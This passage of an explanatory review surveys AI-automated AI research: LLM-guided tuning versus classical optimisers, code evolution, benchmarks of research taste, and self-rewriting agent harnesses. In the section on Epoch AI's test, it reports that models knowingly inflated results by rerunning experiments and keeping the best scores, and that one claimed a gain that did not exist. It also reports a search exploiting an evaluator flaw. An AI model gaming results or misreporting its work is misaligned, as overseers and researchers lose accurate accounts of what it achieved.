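The update undermines both conclusions. An agent choosing among the same 14 settings did worse than random search when it ran on Qwen, but as well as TPE when it ran on Claude Opus 4.6, so the earlier failure came from a weaker model, not from language models in general. The agent that edits code is now 0.0002 ahead of TPE, which is far too little to matter because repeated runs of the same method typically differ by 0.002 or 0.003. With that much noise, it would take about 110 runs of each method to have a good chance of detecting a true difference of 0.001, and the update has only five to eight.

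The hybrid in the table, Centaur, runs CMA-ES but lets a language model replace its proposal in 30 percent of trials, after showing the model the cloud's centre and shape. In one trial, the model rounded two batch sizes to powers of two, which suit graphics processors, and switched to a kind of attention that uses less memory. CMA-ES could have found these changes only by chance. The trial set a new best score.

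Yet in the run that included this trial, the model made 88 of the 275 proposals and found 6 of the 24 improvements, a hit rate of 7 percent, compared with 10 percent for CMA-ES's own proposals. If the hybrid really is better, the model may be helping mainly by leading CMA-ES to regions it would not have tried. But when Qwen3.5-27B controlled 80 percent of the trials, the hybrid ended at 0.9902, far worse than CMA-ES alone.

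The evidence that the hybrid beats TPE is suggestive at best. If the two methods were equally good, a lead as clear as the one in the update would occur about one time in 18. The update also compares nine combinations of method and model with TPE, and nine independent comparisons would produce at least one such lead 40 percent of the time. With Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same hybrid scored slightly worse than TPE.

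### Adjusting settings or changing the design

Critics of autoresearch have said it reinvents hyperparameter tuning, which means adjusting settings such as the learning rate. In an online discussion, Karpathy called this view "wrong and short-sighted", repeating that the agent learns as it goes and can change any code. He conceded that without more specific instructions the agent falls back on something like tuning, and said he had briefly considered calling the project "autotune".

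For a second round, Karpathy told the agent to look for ideas in a related project. The time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, fell from 1.8 hours to 1.65. Some of the changes that helped were new pieces of architecture that adjusting the existing settings could not have produced. But Karpathy supplied part of the direction by telling the agent where to look. One commenter replied that a classical optimiser would have found most of the agent's changes much faster, provided that someone had first turned them into adjustable settings. This condition matters a lot because classical methods leave people to decide what can be adjusted.

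Using a much larger set of experiments, Li (2026) argues in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* that agents do search for new designs. Two agents, based on Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 10,469 experiments over 27 days to find a model that could recognise collisions in dashcam videos. Architecture explained 94 percent of the variation in scores, and all other settings explained the rest. The best design combined two components in a way that Li says no person had proposed.

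The 94 percent figure shows that architecture matters a lot for this task. A random search over the same options would probably have given a high figure too, so the figure is weak evidence about the agents. The agents also had only 120 architectures to choose from, made by combining six feature extractors, five encoders and four ways of combining the results. All of the top 100 experiments used the same extractor, and 50 random draws from these architectures would include it about eight times.

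Li's control is more informative. A fresh random search over the menu reached a best score of 0.965 after 50 experiments, while the agents had reached 0.985 (higher is better). The agents may well have made better proposals, but they also had about 7,500 earlier experiments to learn from, since Li started counting only after the last of four software faults was fixed. An automatic sweep also expanded the handful of ideas from each round into about 25 candidates, so much of the work was conventional tuning. The size of the gap is also hard to interpret, because both scores are higher than the 0.9245 that Li reports as the best result of the whole campaign, and so must come from a different measurement.

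Li's data offer one hint that the agents learned as they went. When Li shuffled the order of the last 3,003 experiments, the shuffled sequence reached high scores sooner than the real one. This would happen if later proposals were better than earlier ones, but it could also happen if a few lucky successes came late.

Agents may have made less progress on a harder task. According to Backlist's summary of *NanoGPT-Bench*, several coding agents, including autoresearch, mostly tuned settings on a months-long research task and recovered only 9.3 percent of the progress people had made.

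### How a default can look like skill

An AI system's early proposals may look excellent because of a default that a person chose. Rodrigues, Vas and colleagues (2026) report a clear case of this in *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?*. They compared a language model, Claude Haiku, with classical methods at picking one of four kinds of predictive model and choosing its settings. They used eight standard tabular datasets, with five random splits of each.

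After a single evaluation, the language-model system had an average accuracy of 88.7 percent, compared with 83.7 percent for random search. This lead came from a fixed configuration that the program always tested first, before consulting the model. The first score was the same with all seven language models that Rodrigues and colleagues tried. Earlier work had credited such early leads to the model's knowledge.

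They then gave random search the same first configuration. The language model was 0.20 percentage points ahead after two evaluations, about level after five and 0.37 points behind after 12. Over those 12 evaluations, the model's proposals raised accuracy by 0.40 points on the data used for the search but left accuracy on held-out data unchanged.

On seven of the datasets the choice of method hardly mattered, because the default was already close to the best that any method found. The exception was a dataset for recognising types of vehicle, where the default scored 73.5 percent, random search 82.4 percent and the language model 73.3 percent. The model kept proposing sensible configurations near the default, and extending the search to 40 evaluations didn't improve its result. Overly cautious proposals also limited the Qwen agent on Karpathy's script, but only some of the seven language models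 had this problem.

A good default is a kind of direction, because it puts somebody's knowledge into the search from the start. People worked out good defaults long ago for familiar kinds of datasets like these. A language model might be able to supply the default for a new kind of problem, but this experiment didn't test that.

### Language models in place of random mutation

Genetic programming, an older method of automated search, evolves computer programs through random edits. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, had a language model write the new versions instead. Such a system keeps an archive of high-scoring programs, prompts the model to improve on some of them, then runs and scores the result. FunSearch found new mathematical constructions, and in 2025 DeepMind's AlphaEvolve extended the approach to algorithms and to the low-level programs that run on AI chips (Oved,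 Pony and colleagues, *Evolution or Illusion?*, 2026).

These systems combine a knowledgeable proposer with an elaborate scheme for selecting and recombining programs, and their successes don't show which part is responsible. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve, an open system similar to AlphaEvolve, with two far simpler procedures. One samples many programs independently from the model and keeps the best. The other shows the model a random selection of its earlier programs that ran successfully, without favouring the better ones. All three methods used Gemini 2.5 models, with a budget of $20 per problem, on nine mathematical problems. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and the other simple procedure did so on six.

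In the independent sampling that Gideoni and colleagues call random, each program draws on the model's knowledge of mathematics and code, unlike a blind mutation. The comparison therefore suggests that most of the performance comes from this knowledge and that the evolutionary machinery adds little. Their budget allowed only one run of ShinkaEvolve per problem, so individual wins could be due to luck. AlphaEvolve, which probably had a much larger budget, also did far better than all three methods on one problem, scoring 593 against 438 for the best of them.

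Human preparation before the search made a bigger difference. ShinkaEvolve found the best-known packing of circles in a square in all three runs when its instructions included expert hints, and in one of three runs when they didn't. For another problem, Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the formulation so that the search covered a larger class of functions. Searching with the old formulation had improved the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. With the new one, all three methods reached 0.3482, a further gain about 20 times as large. None of the methods could have changed the formulation itself, because it was part of the evaluator.

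Selection seems to help on some tasks. In *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote programs that divide up a mobile network's capacity. Repeated sampling and evolution each had ten runs of 64 proposals. Repeated sampling gained little after the first few draws, while evolution kept improving.

Yang and Shi (2026), in *Lineage Is Memory*, examined where such gains come from. In 1,750 runs on nine tasks, a language model revised a prompt or a short program after seeing some of its failures. In half of the conditions it revised the best version found so far, and in the other half it started from the original each time, with the same number of tests in both.

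Building on the best version raised accuracy by an average of 23.8 percentage points across the seven main tasks. More complete feedback did not make up for starting over. The model reached 78.9 percent when it started over each time but saw a summary of every failure, and 94.6 percent when it built on the best version and saw only four failures. Four were enough because each version kept its earlier fixes, so the next four failures it saw were new.

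Most of these runs used GPT-4.1 mini, which is now old. Replacing it with the larger GPT-4.1 as the proposer brought no clear gain, but GPT-4.1 is only slightly more capable. Yang and Shi repeated five of the tasks with the newer Claude Haiku 5.5 and found a similar benefit from inheritance, 22.2 points. The main tasks favoured inheritance because most had hidden rules that the model could learn only from its failures. On two public benchmarks, the benefit averaged 8.8 points.

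One of those benchmarks involves sorting bank customers' questions into 12 categories, and the model often failed to write down the category names revealed in the feedback. Adding a sentence that told it to copy such facts into the prompt raised accuracy from 37.2 to 85.6 percent. The same sentence lowered accuracy by 6.1 points on the other benchmark, where the original prompt already contained the category names. So a loop can gain or lose a lot of accuracy depending on what it carries over from one round to the next, even with the same proposer.

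### Familiar programs and the size of a step

A proposer that keeps returning to the same ideas wastes tries. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) measured this tendency in *Mutation Without Variation*. They asked Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to mutate a small program that steers an agent around a grid, then to mutate the result, and so on for 300 steps. They removed selection by accepting every valid mutation, good or bad, so any loss of variety had to come from the model.

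In 87 percent of these chains, more than 93 percent of the mutations produced a structure that had already appeared. A typical chain of 300 mutations therefore visited at most about 20 structures, and most changes only swapped details such as "left" and "right". The effect appeared with 50 different wordings of the instruction and with other models, though its strength varied. Gurkan and colleagues saw no comparable narrowing with the traditional method of mutation, which replaces random parts of the program with randomly generated code.

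This doesn't make random mutation the better proposer, since random programs vary endlessly but hardly any are useful. The model was also given only the current program and no goal. An agent with a record of its earlier attempts might repeat itself less. Still, the experiment supports the worry that a cautious proposer will fall behind in a long search.

Feedback can narrow proposals further. One of Yang and Shi's tasks was to write a program that reads durations in various formats, such as "1h 30m". The model's programs passed 63.3 percent of the held-out tests when it worked from the original version without feedback, but only 56.2 percent when it saw four failures. This was because it wrote code for the formats it had seen and dropped others it would otherwise have included.

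*What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models in the same evolutionary loop on eight tasks, including planning routes and finding equations that fit data, and collected 72,000 candidates. Models that often improved slightly on the best result so far ended with better scores, and they tended to concentrate on one promising region. Making more novel proposals was not associated with better final scores, and novelty raised the chance of an improvement only when the search stayed close to such a region.

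A run that improves more often will usually end with a higher score, so the link between frequent improvements and a good final score is partly automatic. Models with nearly equal scores before the search scored very differently after it, which is more informative. This suggests that proposing useful changes to a solution is a somewhat different skill from producing a good solution in one attempt. The models were from the generation of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, so the results are a poor guide to how current models search.

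Fisher's geometric model suggests that a proposer must also be good at choosing how far to move. For programs, the length of an edit is a poor measure of this distance, because reversing one comparison can change nearly everything a program does and a long rewrite may change nothing. In *ELMER*, Siper, Khalifa and Togelius (2027) instead measured the distance between two futures-trading programs as the share of moments at which they gave different trading signals.

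Siper and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to make a low, medium or high change on request. The correlation between the requested and actual size of the change was 0.82. When they used the same three words without tying them to measured changes in behaviour, the correlation was 0.02.

They then ran 252 evolutionary searches, each with 1,000 evaluations, and scored each one by how high its best result was and how early it reached it. Searches using the trained model averaged 751, those using hand-designed code edits and no language model averaged 570, and those using Qwen3-8B without the special training averaged −109. This is unusually direct evidence that a language model's proposals can beat traditional mutation for the same number of tests, though here the model needed the special training to do so.

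The budget didn't include training or running the model. The trained model's programs also did better on later market data, averaging 0.45 against 0.35, but Siper and colleagues did not test whether this difference could be due to chance.

### Equal budgets and missing baselines

The number of runs can change which method looks best. Oved and colleagues compared three evolutionary strategies on five tasks, all using GPT-5 mini, with 40 runs of 200 proposals for each strategy and task. On a task about sending data cheaply between computing centres, EvoX came last of the three strategies when each had a single run, but first when each had 40 runs and kept the best result. Papers in this field usually report one to three runs.

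The best way to divide a budget also differed between strategies. With a tenth of the full budget on one task, EvoX did best with 4 runs of 196 proposals each, while another strategy, OpenEvolve, did best with 36 runs of 22 proposals each. Giving both strategies the same number of runs and the same number of proposals per run would have handicapped at least one of them.

Extra runs also give a search more chances to exploit a flaw in the evaluator. On a task about scheduling database transactions, one strategy scored more than four times the previous best because its program scheduled only one of 100 transactions and the evaluator did not detect that the rest were missing. This happened in two of the strategy's 40 runs. At that rate, a researcher has a 5 percent chance of encountering the problem in a single run and an 87 percent chance when reporting the best of 40 runs.

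Many studies lack the most basic control. Yang and Shi audited 27 systems that improve their own code or settings for recommending and ranking items. None had been compared, on an equal budget, with a random search or with a search that restarts from the original version each time. The audit covers only one field, so the practice may be better elsewhere. Without such a baseline, a reader can't tell how much of a reported improvement came from the proposer. On Karpathy's script, random search alone achieved about a quarter of TPE's gain.

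Researchers also disagree about what an equal budget is. *Try Before You Evolve* (2026) gave each of five methods for improving a recommender system 3,600 seconds on a graphics processor, including time spent on failed jobs, but did not equalise how much text the language models could generate. *ExpEvolve* (2026) counts the programs that each method tests, but not the extra language-model calls that its own method makes to propose and judge ideas. Both ways of counting favour methods that use language models more before each test, and this advantage matters most when the tests are quick.

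None of the comparisons with random or classical search used the strongest models of late 2026. Ferreira and colleagues add new Claude models to a public tracker, but the results described here stop at Claude Opus 4.7. Their results with Qwen and Claude Opus 4.6 show how quickly such findings can go out of date. They also leave open whether a stronger model would clearly beat TPE on this task, or whether 14 settings and five-minute trials leave too little room for any model to do so.

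## Choosing what to investigate

Researchers do much more than tune a given training script. Before the search starts, someone has to decide which system to improve, what to measure and whether the result would matter. The AI researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. More recent tests suggest that the hardest part may be deciding what to do after an idea seems to fail.

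### The two parts of research taste

Research taste is skill at choosing which questions and experiments to pursue, measured as progress per experiment. One part is choosing a problem, such as deciding whether to spend a year on cheaper training or on longer memory. The other is choosing the next experiment on that problem, which includes interpreting the last one. Someone can be good at one and bad at the other, for example by designing excellent experiments on a question whose answer isn't useful.

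Taste matters most when a laboratory has more ideas than it has the computing power to test. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, assembled records of 2,653 AI experiments, which used an average of 65 hours each on an H100, a graphics processor for AI, whereas a language model can write down another idea in seconds. Suppose each experiment takes one day to program and three days to run. Programming experiments instantly would make research a third faster, but choosing them well enough to need only half as many would make it twice as fast. With unlimited computing power, the laboratory could run every plausible experiment at once, and taste would matter much less.

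### Judging ideas on paper

The easiest way to test research taste is to show a model descriptions of research and ask which is better. TastyBench, a benchmark from 2025, ranked 38 papers from early 2024 about reinforcement learning for language models by how quickly they gained citations over their first 15 months. A model read summaries of the papers' main ideas and repeatedly picked the better of two, which produced a second ranking. The model's score was the correlation between the two rankings. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did badly, with similar scores.

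No people took the test, so its creators compared the models with a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could read each paper's full introduction and methods, which often discuss the results. It scored 0.525. They reasoned that a judge with superhuman taste should do at least this well from the ideas alone. The models did not, so the creators were confident that the models lacked superhuman taste, but they could not say whether people would have done better. Citations are also an imperfect measure of a good idea, because fashionable topics and famous laboratories attract them too.

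*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton) compared models with human judges. Its benchmark comes from the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month AI safety research fellowship. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points higher on a five-point scale. A model has to predict which proposal that researcher preferred.

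Other researchers' scores implied the same preference an estimated 77 percent of the time. Models ranged from about 41 to 60 percent, and Claude Fable 5 scored highest. Its lead is weak evidence by itself, because if all 19 models had guessed at random on the 92 pairs, the best score would also average about 60 percent. But Fable 5 rose from 48 to 60 percent as it reasoned for longer, and improved just as much when it scored proposals one at a time, so it probably has some real ability.

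Part of the models' difficulty was that they followed instructions too closely. They favoured proposals that answered the question Opus 4.6 had started from, although the scoring guide told them not to focus on this. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points for 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question.

The 77 percent figure applies only to clear cases. Before the discussions and filtering, researchers agreed with each other 53 percent of the time, hardly more than chance. Baig and colleagues analysed the discussions and found that researchers most often disagreed because they had different expectations about the facts, such as whether a technique would work in new situations. Other causes were misreading and different views of how much importance, novelty and feasibility should count.

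### Agreeing with experts and picking winners

Nobody carried out the proposals in TASTE, so the benchmark can't show whether the experts' favourites would have worked. A model that matched the experts' judgments could save researchers time by providing some of the feedback they now give each other, but it would also repeat the experts' mistakes.

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, found that experts can be poor at predicting which research ideas will succeed. They took pairs of ideas from published papers and asked which had done better on a set of benchmarks. Five specialists judged each of 45 pairs about language processing, and their majority vote was right for 22, no better than chance. A model that perfectly predicted that vote would also have been right for only 22. A version of GPT-4.1 that had trained on 6,000 older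 pairs and could search earlier papers was right for 29.

The specialists spent only about nine minutes on each pair. With so few pairs, random guessing would get 29 or more right about 4 percent of the time. But the trained system was also right on 77 percent of a larger set of 1,585 pairs, while untrained models did no better than guessing. The specialists didn't agree much with each other. On average, each sided with the majority 75 percent of the time, compared with the 69 percent expected if all five had guessed at random.

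Even modest accuracy at judging which ideas are better is useful. Suppose a judge's scores and the true values of ideas both follow normal distributions. If the judge picks the better of two ideas 60 percent of the time, its scores have a correlation of about 0.31 with the true values. The idea it scores highest out of 100 will then be, on average, 0.8 standard deviations better than one chosen at random. With 77 percent accuracy the gain is 1.9 standard deviations, and with perfect accuracy it is 2.5.

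### Choosing experiments on a fixed problem

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well models choose experiments by running the experiments they choose. The model under test designs each experiment and interprets the result but never writes code. A separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, does the programming, so a model gains nothing by being a better programmer. The eight tasks cover areas such as selecting training data and making models resist hostile prompts, and each allows 40 hours on one H100. For comparison, 24 human experts studied the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours, then worked with the same coding agent and limits. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

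Jaffe and Sherburn measure taste by how much computing time it saves. If an expert needed 40 hours to reach a given score and a model needed 20, the model's compute multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3 (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about one-thirtieth as much per attempt as the experts. Fable 5.1 had a multiplier of 1.7, but its interval included 1, so it may have been no better than the experts.

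The compute multiplier of the leading models doubled about every three months from December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Yet their final scores, relative to the expert's, doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period. Both can be true if progress slows late in a task. Suppose an expert scores 0.8 after ten hours, 0.9 after 20 and 1.0 after 40. A model that needs half as long to reach any given score gets to 1.0 after 20 hours and 1.1 after 40. Its compute multiplier is 2, but its final score is only 10 percent higher.

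The three-month figure is also uncertain, with a confidence interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months, so over nine months the multiplier could have grown between 3.5-fold and 39-fold. And the trend doesn't show that better taste caused the next improvement in taste, because models also improve when people train them with more computing power.

The tasks suited AI systems in some ways. Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose problems with quick, easily checked results. Because the models did not choose the problems, they could not pick bad ones.

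### An attempt to invent a training method

Research projects without step-by-step guidance have gone less well. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test by Epoch AI, which studies AI progress. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a new way to train a language model after its initial training on text. The target was to match the improvement from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

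On a generous assessment, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. For the same training time, it achieved 15 percent. Fable 5's method did not improve performance, although Fable 5 claimed it did.

The first failure was a lack of new ideas. GPT-5.6 Sol's small gain seems to have come from copying methods it already knew. The models also misjudged or misrepresented their results. Both repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the better scores, and their reasoning shows they knew this would inflate the results. If a useless method were run ten times, its best score would be about 1.5 standard deviations above its true average, so the method would look like progress.

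Execution was a problem too. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, but they still didn't fully match its result. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. Fable 5.1 began to build it, then gave up after several negative experiments. Since SDPO is known to work, Fable 5.1 may have implemented it incorrectly, misjudged what the experiments showed, or both.

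The comparison sets a high bar for the models because someone chose SDPO after it had already succeeded. Many people try to invent training methods, and most of their attempts presumably fail. No human researchers took the test with 3,000 processor hours, so the test doesn't show how the models compare with a typical researcher.

### Two unpublished research questions

Agents in the Epoch AI test had a score to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents without one. It used the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when a model that works on tables of data is given unfamiliar data. For each question, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had to write a paper good enough for a leading AI conference. It had six days, $3,000 to spend on running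 the model, and further credit for experiments.

The original authors reviewed the papers and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The rejections weren't due to poor engineering. The agents repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The authors also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early approaches.

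The projects went wrong when the agents judged their early results. The agent working on tables considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, based on small tests with artificial changes to the data. With 110 hours left, it settled on a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. If each test had only a one in five chance of detecting a real effect, all six would miss it about a quarter of the time, even if every approach worked.

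A copy of the model that saw only the finished draft reviewed the agents' work and never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds. It raised many of the objections that the human experts raised later, but listed the most serious ones among many minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither went back to look for a new approach, and both left more than half of their budget for running the model unspent.

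Kirgis and colleagues repeated the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same failures, except that the model used up its budget in just over two days. But two questions are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written the papers. The agents had no option to report that they had found nothing worth publishing, which may have pushed them towards papers about negative results. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent.

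Opus 5.5 did better than experts in TasteVal partly because it is a newer model than Opus 4.8, and partly because TasteVal gives a score after each experiment that shows whether an approach is working. On an open question, the researcher has to decide whether a disappointing result means the idea is wrong or the test was too weak, and the agents too often assumed the idea was wrong.

### Learning taste from experience

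Models might acquire this judgment quickly. On one view, a researcher's taste consists of generalisations from experiments they have run or read about. A person may run a few hundred large experiments in a career, while AI agents could run thousands a week and share the records with every copy of the system.

Wang and colleagues tested how much such records help by asking Claude Opus 5 to predict the results of new experiments with and without records of earlier ones from the same project. Across five projects, the records raised the average correlation between the predicted and actual rankings from 0.51 to 0.77. When the model picked three experiments out of 16, having the records reduced the gain it lost from missing the best one by 58 percent.

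For this kind of prediction, experience mattered more than general ability. On one project, telling the model to reason as long as possible raised the correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while giving it the records and having it reason as briefly as possible raised it to 0.89. Wang and colleagues also compared 13 language models on this project, and the weakest with records did slightly better than the strongest without them.

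The records helped less in an actual research loop than with the predictions, perhaps because a loop that starts without records soon gathers its own. In a loop with 24 experiments to choose, starting with records from the same project raised the best improvement by 16 percent. Agents may also fail to learn from their own experience. Kirgis and colleagues cite an experiment in which leading models could keep notes on a complex board game but did not improve after 30 trials.

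### Whether taste transfers and lasts

The advantage of running many experiments would be smaller if what a system learned in one field didn't apply in another. When Wang and colleagues gave the model records only from other projects, the average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.73. Starting a research loop with such records raised its best improvement by 12 percent. On one of the five projects, the records didn't help the model pick better experiments. All five projects trained small language models, so the test covers only transfer between similar projects.

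Past successes can also mislead. Variants of a training algorithm called Muon had improved results in most of the projects, so a simple statistical method based on similar past experiments predicted that a Muon variant would help in another project, Nanochat. The variant made Nanochat worse because Nanochat already used Muon. Opus 5 predicted the harm almost exactly without any records of past experiments, so general knowledge can sometimes correct for misleading experience.

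Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, tested transfer to more distant fields. They trained a small model on about 10,600 pairs of ideas about language processing. On new pairs from that field, it picked the better idea 77 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for GPT-5. On pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, both models scored 46 percent. Guessing would score about 25 percent, because a model has to pick the better idea in both orders of presentation.

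GPT-5's lower score suggests that the pairs from other fields were harder. But the small model also lost its entire 16-point lead, so most of its gain from training seems specific to language processing. Some of the learning did transfer. A version trained to reason before answering kept a three-point lead in the other fields, and it scored 67 percent on the pairs that Wen and colleagues collected, which include computer vision and robotics.

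Taste can also become outdated. Training on past results raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 52 to 77 percent, but raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's only from 45 to 54 percent. Wen and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 Turbo improved less partly because it is weaker at reasoning and partly because its knowledge of AI research ended in September 2021.

Faster experiments could also make a system's knowledge outdated sooner, which could cancel their benefit. Suppose a system gains one unit of useful knowledge from each experiment, its field makes an advance every 100 experiments, and each advance makes 1 percent of the system's knowledge obsolete. Its knowledge then levels off at 10,000 units, where each advance removes the 100 units gained since the last one. Running experiments ten times as fast gets the system there in a tenth of the time but doesn't raise the level, because the advances also come ten times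 as fast. Taste would then provide a constant advantage instead of a growing one, unless the system learned more from each experiment or its knowledge stayed useful for longer.

Skill at choosing problems is likely to be the slowest to learn, because each lesson takes a whole project. Wang and colleagues assembled records of 2,653 single experiments. The same number of projects would take about 8 million processor hours if each took 3,000, as in Epoch AI's test. That is 46 times as many hours as the experiments took.

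*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) avoids this problem by using citations as feedback. One model learns to judge which of two papers is better, and a second learns to propose ideas in line with those judgments. Citations are plentiful, but they take years to accumulate, and they reflect what researchers chose to build on, which is not always what works best. Unless better feedback on whole projects becomes available, AI systems will probably become good at choosing the next experiment well before they become good at choosing problems.

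## Systems that rewrite themselves and are kept or discarded by test score

An AI system can become better at research by learning from its experiments or by rewriting part of the program it runs on. A research agent usually consists of a language model and a harness, the surrounding code that controls what input the model receives, which tools it can use and which of its attempts are kept. Because a harness is ordinary code, a coding agent can edit its own.

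A loop counts as recursive self-improvement only if it improves the system making the improvements. Karpathy's loop doesn't qualify because it improved only a product. Yudkowsky was using the phrase "recursive self-improvement" by 2008, according to *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement* (Weng, 2026).

Suppose an agent rewrites its own harness and one rewrite in 20 helps. The loop has made the agent better at finding improvements only if the new agent's rewrites succeed more often, say one time in ten. If they still succeed one time in 20, the agent has become better at its tasks but no better at improving itself. As in any comparison of proposers, a fair test gives the old and new agents the same program to rewrite.

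### Proof before change

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. He called it the Gödel machine, after the logician Kurt Gödel, who had constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves. *2006* (2007), a short history of AI, explains its parts. Axioms describe the hardware, the program itself and what is known about its environment. A formula defines the goal, such as total future reward. A proof searcher systematically checks pairs of a proof and a new program until it finds a proof that switching to the new program would serve the goal better.

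Schmidhuber argues in *Gödel Machines* that any change the machine makes to its own code is globally optimal, because it must first prove that it would gain nothing by searching longer for an alternative. It therefore can't get stuck at a local optimum, as autoresearch can. This holds only if the axioms are correct and the benefit of a change can be proved.

The Gödel machine is safe from bad changes even if its proposals are undirected, because its evaluator never accepts a bad change. But the evaluator is so strict that it would accept almost nothing. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that most changes to an AI system can't be proven beneficial in practice. For example, a new testing tool might help a coding agent or confuse it, depending on the task and on how the agent's language model was trained.

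### Trying changes and keeping an archive

The Darwin Gödel Machine tests changes instead of proving anything about them. Each round has five steps.

- The program picks a parent from an archive of agents, which at first contains only one.
- A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and describes one general improvement.
- The parent makes this change to its own code, which produces a child.
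- The child attempts ten coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the most promising agents attempt further tasks.
- The child joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

The rule for picking parents favours agents that score well and have few working children. Under the published formula, an agent that solves half its tasks and has nine working children is about as likely to be picked as one that solves a fifth of its tasks and has none.

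After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of its SWE-bench tasks, which are reported problems in Python projects, up from the starting agent's 20 percent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the figure rose from 14 to 38 percent. The language models never changed, so all of the gain came from changes to the harness. For example, the starting agent could edit a file only by replacing it entirely, while later agents could replace a single passage. Later agents also made several attempts at a task and picked the best.

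### What removing each part shows

Zhang and colleagues then removed parts of the system to measure what each contributed.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes every rewrite | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always rewrites the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Always rewrites the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

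When the starting agent made every rewrite, the loop still gained 19 points on SWE-bench and 14 on Polyglot, compared with 30 and 24 for the full system. More than half of the gain on each benchmark therefore came from repeated attempts by an unchanging agent. The rest suggests that better agents were also better at rewriting. In the full system, 51 percent of the rewritten agents could still edit code, compared with 33 percent when the starting agent did all the rewriting.

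The version that always rewrites the latest agent made almost no progress. It has no archive, but it also builds on the latest agent even when that agent is worse than its parent, so it is a poor test of whether variety matters. The version that always rewrites the best agent so far removes variety but still selects by score. It scored 10 points lower than the full system on SWE-bench and 8 points lower on Polyglot. The best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored lower than their own parents, and a loop like autoresearch would have discarded both.

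None of the versions made random edits, so these results don't show how directed the proposals were. In every round, o1 decided what to change, working from the same instructions. A better agent could carry out o1's suggestions more reliably but couldn't make better ones.

All versions ran for the same number of rounds, but a full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, while a run without self-modification or without the archive cost about $10,000. The same money would have paid for two runs of either reduced version, with the better result kept. Random variation between runs probably doesn't explain the gaps in score, though, because three full runs on Polyglot averaged 40.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

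The design also assumes that an agent that solves more coding tasks is better at improving itself. Later systems relax this assumption. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes, guides its search by how well an agent's whole line of descendants performs. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) mentions another such system, Hyperagents, in which the agent can edit the procedure that makes the edits.

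### Eight days of AIDE²

In July 2026 the start-up Weco announced AIDE², which rewrites agents that do machine-learning research. Weco's own paper, *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao et al., 2026), describes it as two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent tries to raise a program's score within a fixed budget. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's harness. The system keeps a rewrite only if the new research agent gets a higher average grade than the best one so far on tasks such as training models and solving scheduling-style puzzles.

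Over eight days, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and kept seven. The score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 scored by an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years.

The largest changes were to the agent's search method and memory. The starting agent always worked on its best solution so far and put its entire history into most prompts. The final agent divided its attempts among five strategies, from cautious edits to complete rewrites. It used the more successful strategies more often but still tried the others, and every five steps it continued its best solution under a different strategy. It also replaced the history with a short summary. By the end of a run, its prompts were typically 7 to 50 times shorter, so a fixed budget allowed more attempts.

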